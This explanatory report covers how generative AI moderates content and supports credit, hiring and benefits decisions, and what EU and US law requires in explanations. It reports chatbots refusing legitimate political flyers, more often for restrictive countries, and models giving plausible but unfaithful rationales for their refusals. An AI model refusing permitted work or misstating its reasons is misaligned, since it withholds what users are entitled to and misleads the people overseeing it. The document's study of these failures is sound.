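# Explaining content moderation and consequential decisions made with generative AI

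## What is being explained, to whom, and why

An explanation of an automated decision is an account of why a computer system, or an organisation using one, treated a person or their content as it did. People wanted such explanations long before generative AI, when lenders scored borrowers by formula and platforms filtered posts by keyword. Generative models, which produce text, images or other content, change the problem because they can apply a written policy to a case and then write a fluent but possibly false explanation of the result. Every such decision involves two parties: the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the AI system to make or support the decision, and the affected person, whose content, account or application the decision concerns.

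### Three settings

Social media platforms use large language models as policy classifiers, giving the model a written policy and a user's post and asking whether the post breaks the policy. This is attractive partly because the policies are long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 26,298 words in Meta's policy, far more than a human moderator can consider anew for each post. By March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had begun testing moderation tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reported that such models had already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta (2026) promised that people would keep a key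 role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Language models can also write to users. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report from the European civil-society law centre ECNL, lists user notification among their moderation tasks, along with removal and flagging.

Suppose a user writes that a stranger shouted a slur at her brother on the bus, and that nobody should have to hear that word. She spells out the slur in quotation marks. The platform's policy forbids slurs but allows people to quote them to condemn them. The policy classifier labels the post hate speech, and the platform removes it.

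Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) shows that software that misses this distinction suppresses people who are arguing against hate. Posts that mention hateful words in order to oppose them may be a small share of the total. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) removed quotations and replaced slurs in replies that opposed hate, and the measured toxicity of those replies barely changed. Newer models handle context better than the old filters did, but the Oversight Board, the independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, warned in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

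Generative systems also moderate their own output. When a user asks for a text or an image, the model may decline in its own words (a refusal), or a separate filter may block the result. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models with requests for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about permissive countries. Some refusals came with no explanation, while others cited law, policy or safety.

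In credit, employment and public benefits, the model's output is about a person. An employer may have a model score CVs against a job description, and a benefits office may have one summarise a claim for a caseworker. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) simulates a hiring workflow in which every application receives a salary, a ranked list of jobs and a written rationale. A person often signs the final decision, which complicates the explanation. If the caseworker read only the summary, anything the model left out is part of the reason for the outcome.

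### How a language model reaches a verdict

The deployer writes an instruction, for example to decide whether a post breaks a policy. Software joins the instruction, the policy and the case into one text, the prompt. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes the prompt as q = (instruction, policy, content) and the quantity of interest as P(y = 1 | q), the probability that the content violates the policy, given that prompt. The output consists of a label, a probability for the label, and the text of the model's reasoning.

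The case can contain more than the post. The example prompt in that work also includes the username, bio, stated country, follower count and the account's recent content. Any of these can change the probability, whether or not the rationale mentions them.

When a model writes its reasoning before the label, the reasoning can influence the label, because the model computes the label from text that includes the reasoning. A rationale that the deployer requests after the label cannot have produced it.

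Older classifiers learned the policy indirectly. Human annotators labelled many posts under written guidelines, and engineers trained a model to reproduce the labels, so changing the policy could mean new labels and new training. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) describe the newer arrangement, in which changing the policy means editing a text. They warn that turning paragraphs into bullet points or altering punctuation can significantly change a model's output. *Case as Judge* (2026) likewise notes that a minor revision of the policy's wording can reverse the decision on an unchanged post.

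The same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Part of this variation is deliberate, because software usually draws each token at random according to the computed probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but in practice some variation remains. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to the way servers process many users' requests in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order of the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen.

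How often a model changes its decision on the same input depends on the model and the task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small, older models as graders. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Some newer models do not offer the temperature setting while they reason. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) ran 572 unchanged CVs seven times through two such models from OpenAI. Its reference shortlist for each pool was the five CVs with the best average scores. In an average run, 18% of the shortlisted CVs fell out of the top five with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% with GPT-6 Luna, partly because coarse scores left candidates tied at the cut-off. Refusals also vary. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a small Llama model changed its decision at least once across 20 configurations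 for 32% of 876 harmful prompts.

Most verdicts are more stable than that. When Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of Bluesky's moderation policy they gave each model, 95–96% of the labels stayed the same. The labels that changed were probably mostly for close calls, and a slur inside quotation marks could well be one.

A credit scorecard is a table that awards fixed points for a short list of factors, such as income, years in a job and missed payments. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. The same application always gets the same total, and anyone with the table can see which factor lost the applicant the most points. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which compares language models with a fixed decision function for advising students, treats the function's repeatability as guaranteed by its design, with no experiment needed to confirm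 it.

Deployers can use a language model to fill in a scorecard. Ul Haq and colleagues had their models rate each CV on seven criteria, including skills, experience and education, and then combined the ratings with a fixed formula. Anyone can inspect the formula, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a candidate's experience a middling rating. Repeatability alone doesn't provide reasons either. The same researchers tested two "decision models", which return probabilities without generating text. One of them, Laya, produced identical scores in all seven runs but no rationale for any of them.

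### Cause, justification and contestability

With a scorecard, people can answer several questions from one table. When a language model replaces the scorecard, each question needs a separate answer, and people call each of these answers an "explanation".

The *cause* of an output is whatever in the input, the model or its settings led to it. For the post about the bus, the cause may be the slur alone, regardless of the quotation marks. Or it may be something in the user's bio, or a clumsy sentence in the policy. A claim about cause implies something about what would have happened if the cause had been different, so a deployer can test it. For example, the deployer can keep the slur, change the bio, and rerun the classifier several times to see whether the label changes.

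The *justification* is the rule that makes the decision right, if it is right. Here that is the ban on slurs together with its exception for condemnation. Justification does not depend on what happens inside the model. "The post contains a slur" might accurately state the cause of the removal without justifying it, because the policy permits quoting a slur to condemn it. A classifier may also reach the correct label through an irrelevant feature of the post, in which case the decision is justified by a rule that played no part in producing it.

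*Contestability* requires telling people what they need to know to challenge a decision: the passage at issue, the rule, whether any exception was considered, whether software or a person decided, and where and by when to appeal. The exception is easy to leave out, but it often decides the outcome. When Majumdar and colleagues compared two models that disagreed on whether a post was rude or safe, gemma4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while qwen3.5 cited the exceptions to it. A user who learns only that her post "contained a slur" cannot tell whether the classifier considered and rejected the exception she would claim or missed it.

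Ordinary questions mix requests for a justification with requests for a cause. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way of sorting explanations by the question they answer, such as "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to". If a user whose post was removed for containing a slur asks why an exception in the policy did not apply, she is asking for a justification. If she asks whether the post would have stayed up with asterisks in the slur, she is asking about the cause, and quoting the policy will not answer her question.

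### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what produced the decision, while plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the user's bio was the deciding factor in the classifier's decision to remove a post, but the stated rationale is "contains a slur attacking an ethnic group". That rationale is plausible but unfaithful. A notice citing the bio would be faithful, but most readers would find it implausible.

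Language models learn from text in which people give reasons, so they easily produce plausible ones. The Oversight Board found that models sometimes refused to criticise Mohammed bin Salman or Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders. The same models produced the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles III. Such a policy would have blocked both requests, so it cannot explain the difference. The Board used a small number of prompts and could not establish the real cause, but it concluded that the reasons models offer are "not a reliable explanation for their behavior".

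Agreement between a rationale and its label does not establish that the cited rules produced the label. In the Bluesky experiments, gemma4 and qwen3.5 cited similar rules when they gave the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82) and less similar ones when their labels differed (0.58). One would expect this pattern if the rules determined the labels, but also if each model wrote a rationale to fit a label it had reached some other way. Human readers cannot tell which happened by judging which rationale sounds better, and they may not agree on that judgment. When two of the study's researchers assessed how well each model's citations supported its decision in the disputed cases, their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

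### What explanations are for

EU and US laws require some explanations. These requirements have different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

People want explanations so they can contest errors. To do that, they need to know the rule and how to challenge the decision, but seldom what caused it. The user who quoted the slur can win her appeal by pointing to the exception, regardless of what happened inside the classifier. The reviewer needs the same information, along with the post and its context. There will be many errors to contest. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, human annotators agreed with only 55% of the flags raised by the most accurate model that Majumdar and colleagues tested. This figure is rough because the sample contained few harmful posts.

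Well-known users can at least draw attention to a mistake. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that Meta blamed errors in its systems after restrictions hit Lula's campaign in Brazil, the No Kings coalition and a Florida Senate candidate. Jasmine Ault, a Toronto resident, had less luck when she lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026. According to press reports collected in SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), Meta told her that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", never said which rule, and closed her appeal within minutes. It is unclear whether software or a person made the decision, but in either case she had nothing specific to argue against.

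Detecting discrimination requires knowing what caused the decisions in many cases. No single refusal could have revealed the gap between 14% and 34% that the Oversight Board found; it appeared only when researchers compared requests that differed in the country concerned. A rejected applicant will rarely read in a rationale that her name counted against her. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for such effects by changing only the name or a stated demographic attribute on a CV and scoring it again. With GPT-6 Luna, these changes pushed between 24.5% and 50% of the original top-five candidates off the shortlist, depending on the group, but rerunning the model without any changes also displaced about 30%. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on scores or ranks for either OpenAI model, though they warn that the noise could be hiding one. Such tests need access to the system and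 many runs, so they fall to auditors, regulators or the deployer, while the affected person can do little more than raise a suspicion.

A duty to give reasons also constrains decision-makers, who have to find a reason before acting and must expect others to demand the same treatment in the next case. This works only if the stated reason governs the next case, which the supposed policy on named leaders did not. Internal reviewers and regulators therefore need both the justification and a faithful record of how the deployer reached the decision. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, York and McSherry (2026) argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that accountability has to keep pace with automation. Language models make that harder. Palla and colleagues point out that auditors struggle when nobody tracks changes to the prompt or can say who is responsible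 for a decision. A log of the exact prompt, settings and output still shows what happened on the day, even if a rerun cannot confirm it, so *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* goes too far in treating audit trails as unreliable whenever a model can answer the same input differently.

Legitimacy concerns whether people have good grounds to accept a decision-maker's authority, even when they lose. People who lose need a justification they can understand, and the wider public needs some assurance that it is honest, since a plausible explanation can lead people to accept a system that doesn't deserve it. Accuracy figures meet only part of this need. In November 2026 Meta said that its newer AI systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than humans, while employees quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) called the change "a mess" and said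 the systems often missed nuance. If Meta's figure is right, the public has a reason to prefer the new system, but the woman whose brother was abused on the bus still has no explanation of why her post was removed. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to be open about its assessments of the new models and to allow independent oversight of how it makes decisions during the transition.

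## Duties to explain the removal or restriction of content

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) contains the most detailed legal duty to explain a moderation decision. This EU regulation for online services has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 17, any company that hosts users' content must send the user a statement of reasons when it restricts that content or the user's account. Small companies are not exempt, so the duty covers hobby forums as well as Facebook. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds further duties when software makes an important decision without real human involvement. Legislators adopted the DSA a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and how far it applies to chatbots is still partly unsettled.

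### Article 17 as a checklist

Article 17, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces in full, requires a provider to explain any restriction it imposes because it considers a user's content illegal or contrary to its terms and conditions. Restrictions include removing a post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, stopping payments to its author, suspending all or part of the service, and closing an account. Users often can't detect a demotion, so the explanation may be the only sign they get.

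The duty applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, "regardless of why or how" the provider imposed it, so it covers decisions made by a policy classifier as well as those made by a moderator. Providers do not have to give a statement when they have no electronic contact details for the user, when the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material (roughly, spam), or when they act on an official order under Article 9.

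For the woman who quoted the slur shouted at her brother, a statement that follows the article's list could look like this:

| Article 17(3) requires | Entry for the post about the bus |
|---|---|
| (a) The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | We removed your post of 12 November throughout the EU. The removal has no end date. Your account stays open. |
| (b) The facts and circumstances relied on, including whether someone reported the content | Your post spells out a slur for an ethnic group. The word is in quotation marks, and you write that a stranger shouted it at your brother. Nobody reported the post. We found it in our own checks. |
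| (c) Any use of automated means to find the content or to decide | Software found the post and decided to remove it. Nobody on our staff read it first. |
| (d) For illegal content, the legal ground and why it applies | We do not allege that the post is illegal. |
| (e) For a breach of terms, the clause and why the content breaks it | Section 4 of our hate speech policy bans slurs. It also lets you quote a slur to condemn it. That exception does not cover your post because … |
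| (f) The routes of redress | You can complain to us free of charge within six months, go to a certified dispute body, or go to court. |

The mistake comes to light when someone has to explain why the exception for posts that condemn slurs does not apply. The post says that nobody should have to hear the word, which condemns it, so the exception does apply and a careful platform would restore the post. If the notice says only "your post violated our hate speech policy", the platform never has to give that explanation, and neither the platform nor the user learns that the classifier overlooked the exception.

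The short notice probably breaches Article 17(4), which requires a statement to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and to let the user use the routes of redress effectively. But *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that this standard comes with no benchmark or guidance, which leaves providers to choose how much detail to give.

The statement gives the user the facts, the rule applied and a way to object, but it does not describe how the model works. The provider must disclose that it used software and for what purpose, but Article 17 does not require it to name the model, quote the prompt, give a probability or explain how the model assigned the post its label.

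However, the words "relied on" do link the statement to what actually happened. Suppose the classifier's prompt included the woman's bio, and the bio changed the decision. A notice that mentioned only the slur would then omit a circumstance the platform relied on, even if every sentence in it were true. How a court would apply those words to a language model is an open question. A platform can avoid part of the problem by keeping the bio out of the prompt.

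### The general rules behind each notice

Article 14 requires providers to tell users in advance, through their terms, what restrictions they may impose and what policies, procedures and tools they use for moderation, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. The terms must be in plain language, and providers must apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights.

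Policy classifiers make this duty harder to meet because the policy in the prompt and the policy on the website can differ. An engineer might add a line to the prompt telling the model to treat any spelled-out slur as a violation. If the public policy still contains the exception for condemnation, the statement of reasons will cite a rule that the classifier did not apply. A deployer should compare the two texts whenever either changes.

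Article 15 requires public reports at least once a year, with exemptions for small companies. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. The largest services report every six months, as *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) notes, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets common templates so that readers can compare the reports. A regulator or journalist can use an average error rate to estimate how often to expect mistakes, but the woman cannot use it to find out whether the platform was wrong about her post.

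### When moderation is also a solely automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, with exceptions, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* explain how this prohibition bears on content moderation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted the final version (2.0) on 17 September 2026. The guidelines interpret the GDPR and do not bind the courts.

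Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a platform's decision outside Article 22. According to the EDPB's consultation draft (2025), a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is not meaningful, or if the person "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation. The second test comes from a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on credit scores. Older guidance cited in the draft also requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. A moderator who sees the classifier's label with a fluent rationale and confirms nearly every case in a few seconds probably fails these tests. A more persuasive rationale may make the review less meaningful, because it gives the moderator less reason to read the post.

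The effect on the user must also be significant. The draft says only that some removals of allegedly illegal content may have such an effect. The criteria in the older guidance are effects on someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, lasting impact or, at the extreme, exclusion or discrimination. Losing one post about a bus ride would rarely qualify, but a trader might be significantly affected by losing the account they use to find customers. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found a significant effect in a milder case, after X reduced the visibility of an account that the Dutch technology researcher Danny Mekić used for work. In a parallel ruling, the court held that X had not given Mekić an adequate statement of reasons under Article 17.

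A solely automated decision with significant effects can be lawful, for example where EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. The EDPB (2026) says in its report on the public consultation that version 2.0 recognises content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest and the DSA as providing such safeguards. Platforms needed both points because posts often reveal ethnicity, religion or political opinion, and Article 22 bars automated decisions based on such data unless the person explicitly consents or there is a substantial public interest.

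The EDPB made that change in its section on notice-and-action systems, through which people report illegal content. In the bus case, nobody reported the post, and the platform removed it under its own terms. It is less clear whether the same exception covers such a removal. The platform could argue instead that it needs automation to perform its contract with the user, but the GDPR would then entitle her to have a person review the decision.

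The draft warns that some existing tools, such as pattern recognition, are fairly often wrong, and that even a low error rate produces many errors on a large service. A classifier that checks ten million posts a day and wrongly removes one in a thousand makes 10,000 mistakes a day. The draft doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, but it treats such mistakes as a problem of fairness and accuracy under data protection law and lists damaged reputations and suppressed lawful speech among the consequences.

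The draft also covers what platforms must tell users. They must give everyone the GDPR's standard information about the use of personal data. Where Article 22 applies, they must also say that they make automated decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the likely consequences. Article 17 of the DSA does not require information about how the system decides, but platforms must provide its statement of reasons whether or not Article 22 applies. Courts have mostly settled in disputes over credit how much a person can learn under the GDPR about her own case.

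Businesses and their associations sent 18 of the 33 replies to the consultation, and many of them objected to this reading of Article 22. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) called the reading excessive because it seemed to treat most automated enforcement as automated decision-making. The EDPB responded to such criticism with a footnote in the guidelines' section on advertising.

EDRi, a network of civil-society groups, argues in its *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025) that human oversight is impossible, and so cannot comply with the GDPR, when a system's operators cannot understand its logic. Taken literally, this would rule out language models as moderators, since their operators can't fully trace how they reach a label. But a reviewer can overrule a model without understanding it if she reads the post and the policy herself,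 although she cannot confirm that the model's stated reason was the real one.

### Refused prompts, blocked outputs and suspended accounts

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) defines as services that store, at a user's request, information that the user provides. Social networks clearly qualify. Chatbots are harder to classify, and the European Commission's first decision about one does not settle whether they are hosting services.

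On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that the service had 159 million monthly users in the EU, against a threshold of 45 million. OpenAI must meet the additional duties by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Those duties include risk assessments and independent audits, but not Article 17, which applies to hosting services. The Act leaves it unclear whether a search engine is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service, partly because it stores what users type and the custom chatbots they build.

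Even if they are right, an ordinary refusal probably falls outside Article 17. When a chatbot declines to write a flyer criticising a minister, the provider may well regard the prompt as a breach of its terms. But the refusal does not hide or delete the prompt, which stays in the user's chat history. A lawyer would have to argue that declining one request suspends the service "in part". Every refusal would then need a notice stating the legal or contractual ground and the routes of redress, which fits poorly with how people use chatbots. Some of the refusals the Oversight Board collected came without explanation, which Article 17 probably allows.

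Article 17 may not cover a separate filter that blocks a finished text or image, because it protects information "provided by the recipient of the service", meaning the user, and here the model produced the output. The user's claim is stronger if she uploaded her own photo and the filter blocked an edited version of it. There is little doubt once she publishes an output. If she posts the picture on a social network and the network takes it down, she provided the content, and the network owes her a statement of reasons regardless of which software generated it.

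Suspending a chatbot account fits the article best, because the article lists account suspension as a restriction and the user provided the prompts or files that led to it. The main doubt is whether the chatbot is a hosting service. A provider that suspends an EU user for breaking its content rules would be wise to send a full statement anyway, identifying the conversation and the clause, since the notice takes little effort and the chatbot could be classified as a hosting service. The article would not cover a suspension for an unpaid bill, which has nothing to do with what the user wrote. If someone depends on the account for work and software suspended it without human involvement, Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply.

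Articles 14 and 15 apply more broadly because they cover all intermediary services, including search engines that fall under the Act. A chatbot classed as such a service should have to describe in its terms which requests it restricts and what tools it uses to do so. A user whose prompt is refused could then read those terms, but they would not explain the refusal.

Regulators and courts have yet to test most of this. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many answers to come only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a summary updated in October 2026, reports that the case law has not clarified whether individuals can sue over breaches of the Act or must leave enforcement to the authorities. The Amsterdam court decided Mekić's claim, but a Dutch district court cannot settle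 the question for the whole EU.

### What platforms actually file

Online platforms, except small ones, must also submit their statements of reasons to the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission opened to the public in September 2023. Before that, outsiders had to rely on periodic totals. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary because it records individual decisions and platforms update it continuously.

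Each record has 35 fields. The platform states whether it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms, and picks one of 17 broad categories. Fourteen of these name a type of harm and three are residual, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning*. Fields for a more specific category are optional. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that platforms can also use free-text fields to describe the facts behind a decision or the reason the content is illegal.

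*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The researchers compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. They also found that the platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and that the structure did not fully suit what the platforms had to report.

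Platforms automate most content moderation, if the records are accurate. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* examined 156 million records from two months and found that platforms detected and decided most cases by automated means. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) examined 439 million records filed by eight very large platforms. They found that the vast majority of decisions were automated and that the platforms applied them uniformly across the EU.

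These shares are only as reliable as the platforms' answers. X reported using no automation, while TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Differences that large probably reflect how platforms count and report decisions as well as how they moderate. The automation fields also do not distinguish language models from keyword filters, so they cannot show how many decisions generative models now make.

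*Towards More Granular Reasoning*, citing earlier research, reports that most submissions give no reason more specific than a violation of the terms and conditions. It uses language models to connect the database's broad categories with particular clauses in platforms' terms. This could help researchers work out which rule a platform might have applied, but it cannot identify the rule the platform did apply if nobody recorded it.

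The notice a user received may have been more detailed than the record in the database. Platforms must keep personal data out of the database, so they may have to cut details that made the notice specific, such as the sentence about the woman's brother. This does not justify leaving out the clause, because a record for her post could name the ban on slurs and the exception for condemnation without identifying anyone.

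### The burden of giving reasons

Eight platforms were making 3.5 million decisions a day, which meant issuing about 40 statements of reasons every second. Critics of duties like Article 17 argue that nobody can write individual explanations on that scale, so platforms will either send boilerplate or moderate less. They also fear that spammers and abusers will learn from detailed reasons how to avoid detection.

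The Act partly addresses this by exempting spam from the duty and requiring only as much precision as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. Most entries in the table above are facts the platform's software already has, such as the date, the type of restriction, the clause and whether anyone reported the post. A small forum has to write its notices by hand, but it also removes few posts. Explaining why the clause applies and the exception doesn't is the expensive part. Generative models can produce that text cheaply, which weakens the argument from cost. But they also let a platform send millions of specific-sounding reasons that nobody has checked, and users may find these harder to challenge than boilerplate.

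US federal law contains no general duty to explain moderation, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over removals. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 requiring large platforms to give reasons for moderation decisions. Florida's law goes beyond the DSA by requiring "a thorough explanation of the algorithms used" to flag the content. In 2022 one federal appeals court found Florida's requirement to explain each decision unduly burdensome and probably unconstitutional, while another upheld the simpler duty in Texas. The Supreme Court set aside both judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and told the lower courts to examine whether the required explanations unduly burden the platforms' own speech.

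The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 relies more on complaints. Services must run a complaints procedure for users whose content they take down, and their terms must describe any technology they use to find illegal content proactively. The largest services must also follow their own terms when they remove content or suspend users. The Act has no general equivalent of the statement of reasons, although the largest services must normally give recognised news publishers reasons and a chance to respond before removing their content. Under the Act, the woman who quoted the slur could complain about the removal, but she might not know which rule the platform had applied.

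## Duties to explain refusals of credit, work and benefits

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, used software to rate her as not creditworthy. The information the company later gave her, including a score, suggested very good credit. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), now the leading judgment on what the GDPR lets people learn about an automated decision in their own case. Other EU and US laws go further and cover some decisions that a person makes with a model's help.

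### What a refused customer can learn under the GDPR

The customer, called CK in the judgment, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The company lost in October 2019 but disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

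CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said this should include the data used for each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check its answer. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

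Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, and Article 22(3) lets them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court read the two provisions together because people cannot effectively contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand. It concluded in paragraph 57 that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

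Under paragraph 58, a person has the right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" means that the explanation is legally required to be faithful to the procedure used. If the real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result that CK received, the company had to explain the difference (paragraph 65). The case concerned a conventional credit score, but the same wording should apply to a language model. A lender that refuses a loan and then asks a model to write a convincing reason has not explained the procedure it actually applied.

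The Court also held, in paragraph 59, that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a language model, this would rule out answering a request with only the full prompt and pages of the model's reasoning. Under paragraph 61, a complicated system does not relieve the company of its duty to explain, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used.

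Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation because it describes what change to the input would have changed the decision. For example, if the company had told her that she would have passed with a different address and otherwise the same data, she would have learned that her score depended on where she lived. She could then have argued that this was unfair or that the address was out of date.

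The Court wrote that a national court "could" accept such an answer for profiling like CK's, so it is not guaranteed to suffice for every system. It is also easier to produce for a scorecard than for a language model, whose outputs can vary between identical runs. An employer that changes one line of a CV and reruns the model once therefore cannot tell whether the change affected the result.

CK could also use the general right of access in Article 15 to obtain her data, including the credit profile the company had created, and check it for errors. This matters when the explanation is accurate but the data is wrong. A company might truthfully tell an applicant that missed payments lowered her score, even though someone else had missed those payments.

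### Trade secrets

Companies often answer requests like CK's by saying that disclosure would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law normally excluded access to personal data when disclosure would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot use such a rule to settle conflicts between access and secrecy in advance.

The company must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information contains other people's data, as the expert's list of comparison scores would have. The authority can order full or partial disclosure, but the person should still receive some information.

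A deployer may regard its prompt as a secret, for instance if it contains the criteria a bank uses to detect risky borrowers. After this judgment, it can still try to protect the exact wording, but it cannot decide on its own to tell the applicant nothing. The procedure's weakness is that somebody has to start it. CK had to file a complaint, go through two rounds of litigation and wait more than five years after her first court victory to get this far over a €10 contract, and most people will give up earlier.

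### When a score counts as the decision

All of this depends on the decision being solely automated. Credit agencies used to argue that they made no such decisions, because they only supplied a score and the lender decided. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting secret.

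The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice worried that if only the bank were treated as making a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

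The judges had paused CK's case to wait for *SCHUFA*. The Vienna court then maintained its questions, because *SCHUFA* had settled when the right arises but not what the explanation must contain.

The *SCHUFA* ruling could apply to companies that sell AI assessments of job applicants. If employers reject nearly everyone with a low score, the seller may be making the decisions. Whether the seller owes applicants an explanation also depends on whether it controls how their data is used or only processes the data on the employer's instructions. The ruling is harder to apply when a language model summarises a benefits claim without recommending an outcome. The caseworker has no score to follow, but the summary may still determine her decision. *SCHUFA* concerned a probability value, and how far its reasoning extends to text is unclear.

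### The earlier dispute over a right to explanation

Scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied it in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). The words "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71, and recitals help to interpret a law but create no duties. The European Parliament had proposed putting a similar phrase in the binding text, but the legislators left it out. The paper also noted that Article 15 repeats the wording of the articles on information that companies give people before any decision exists, and concluded that it entitled people only to a general description of the system.

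Selbst and Powles argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. The Court reasoned similarly in CK's case. It used recital 71 and Article 22(3) to interpret Article 15(1)(h), and extended the right to information to cover the result as well as the system.

The sceptics lost on whether the right exists, but two of them, Wachter and Mittelstadt, had anticipated a way to satisfy it. Later in 2017, they and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations to inform people without disclosing an algorithm. The right is still restricted to solely automated decisions, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) also points out, so a company can avoid the duty by giving a person a real part in the decision.

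### Article 86 of the AI Act

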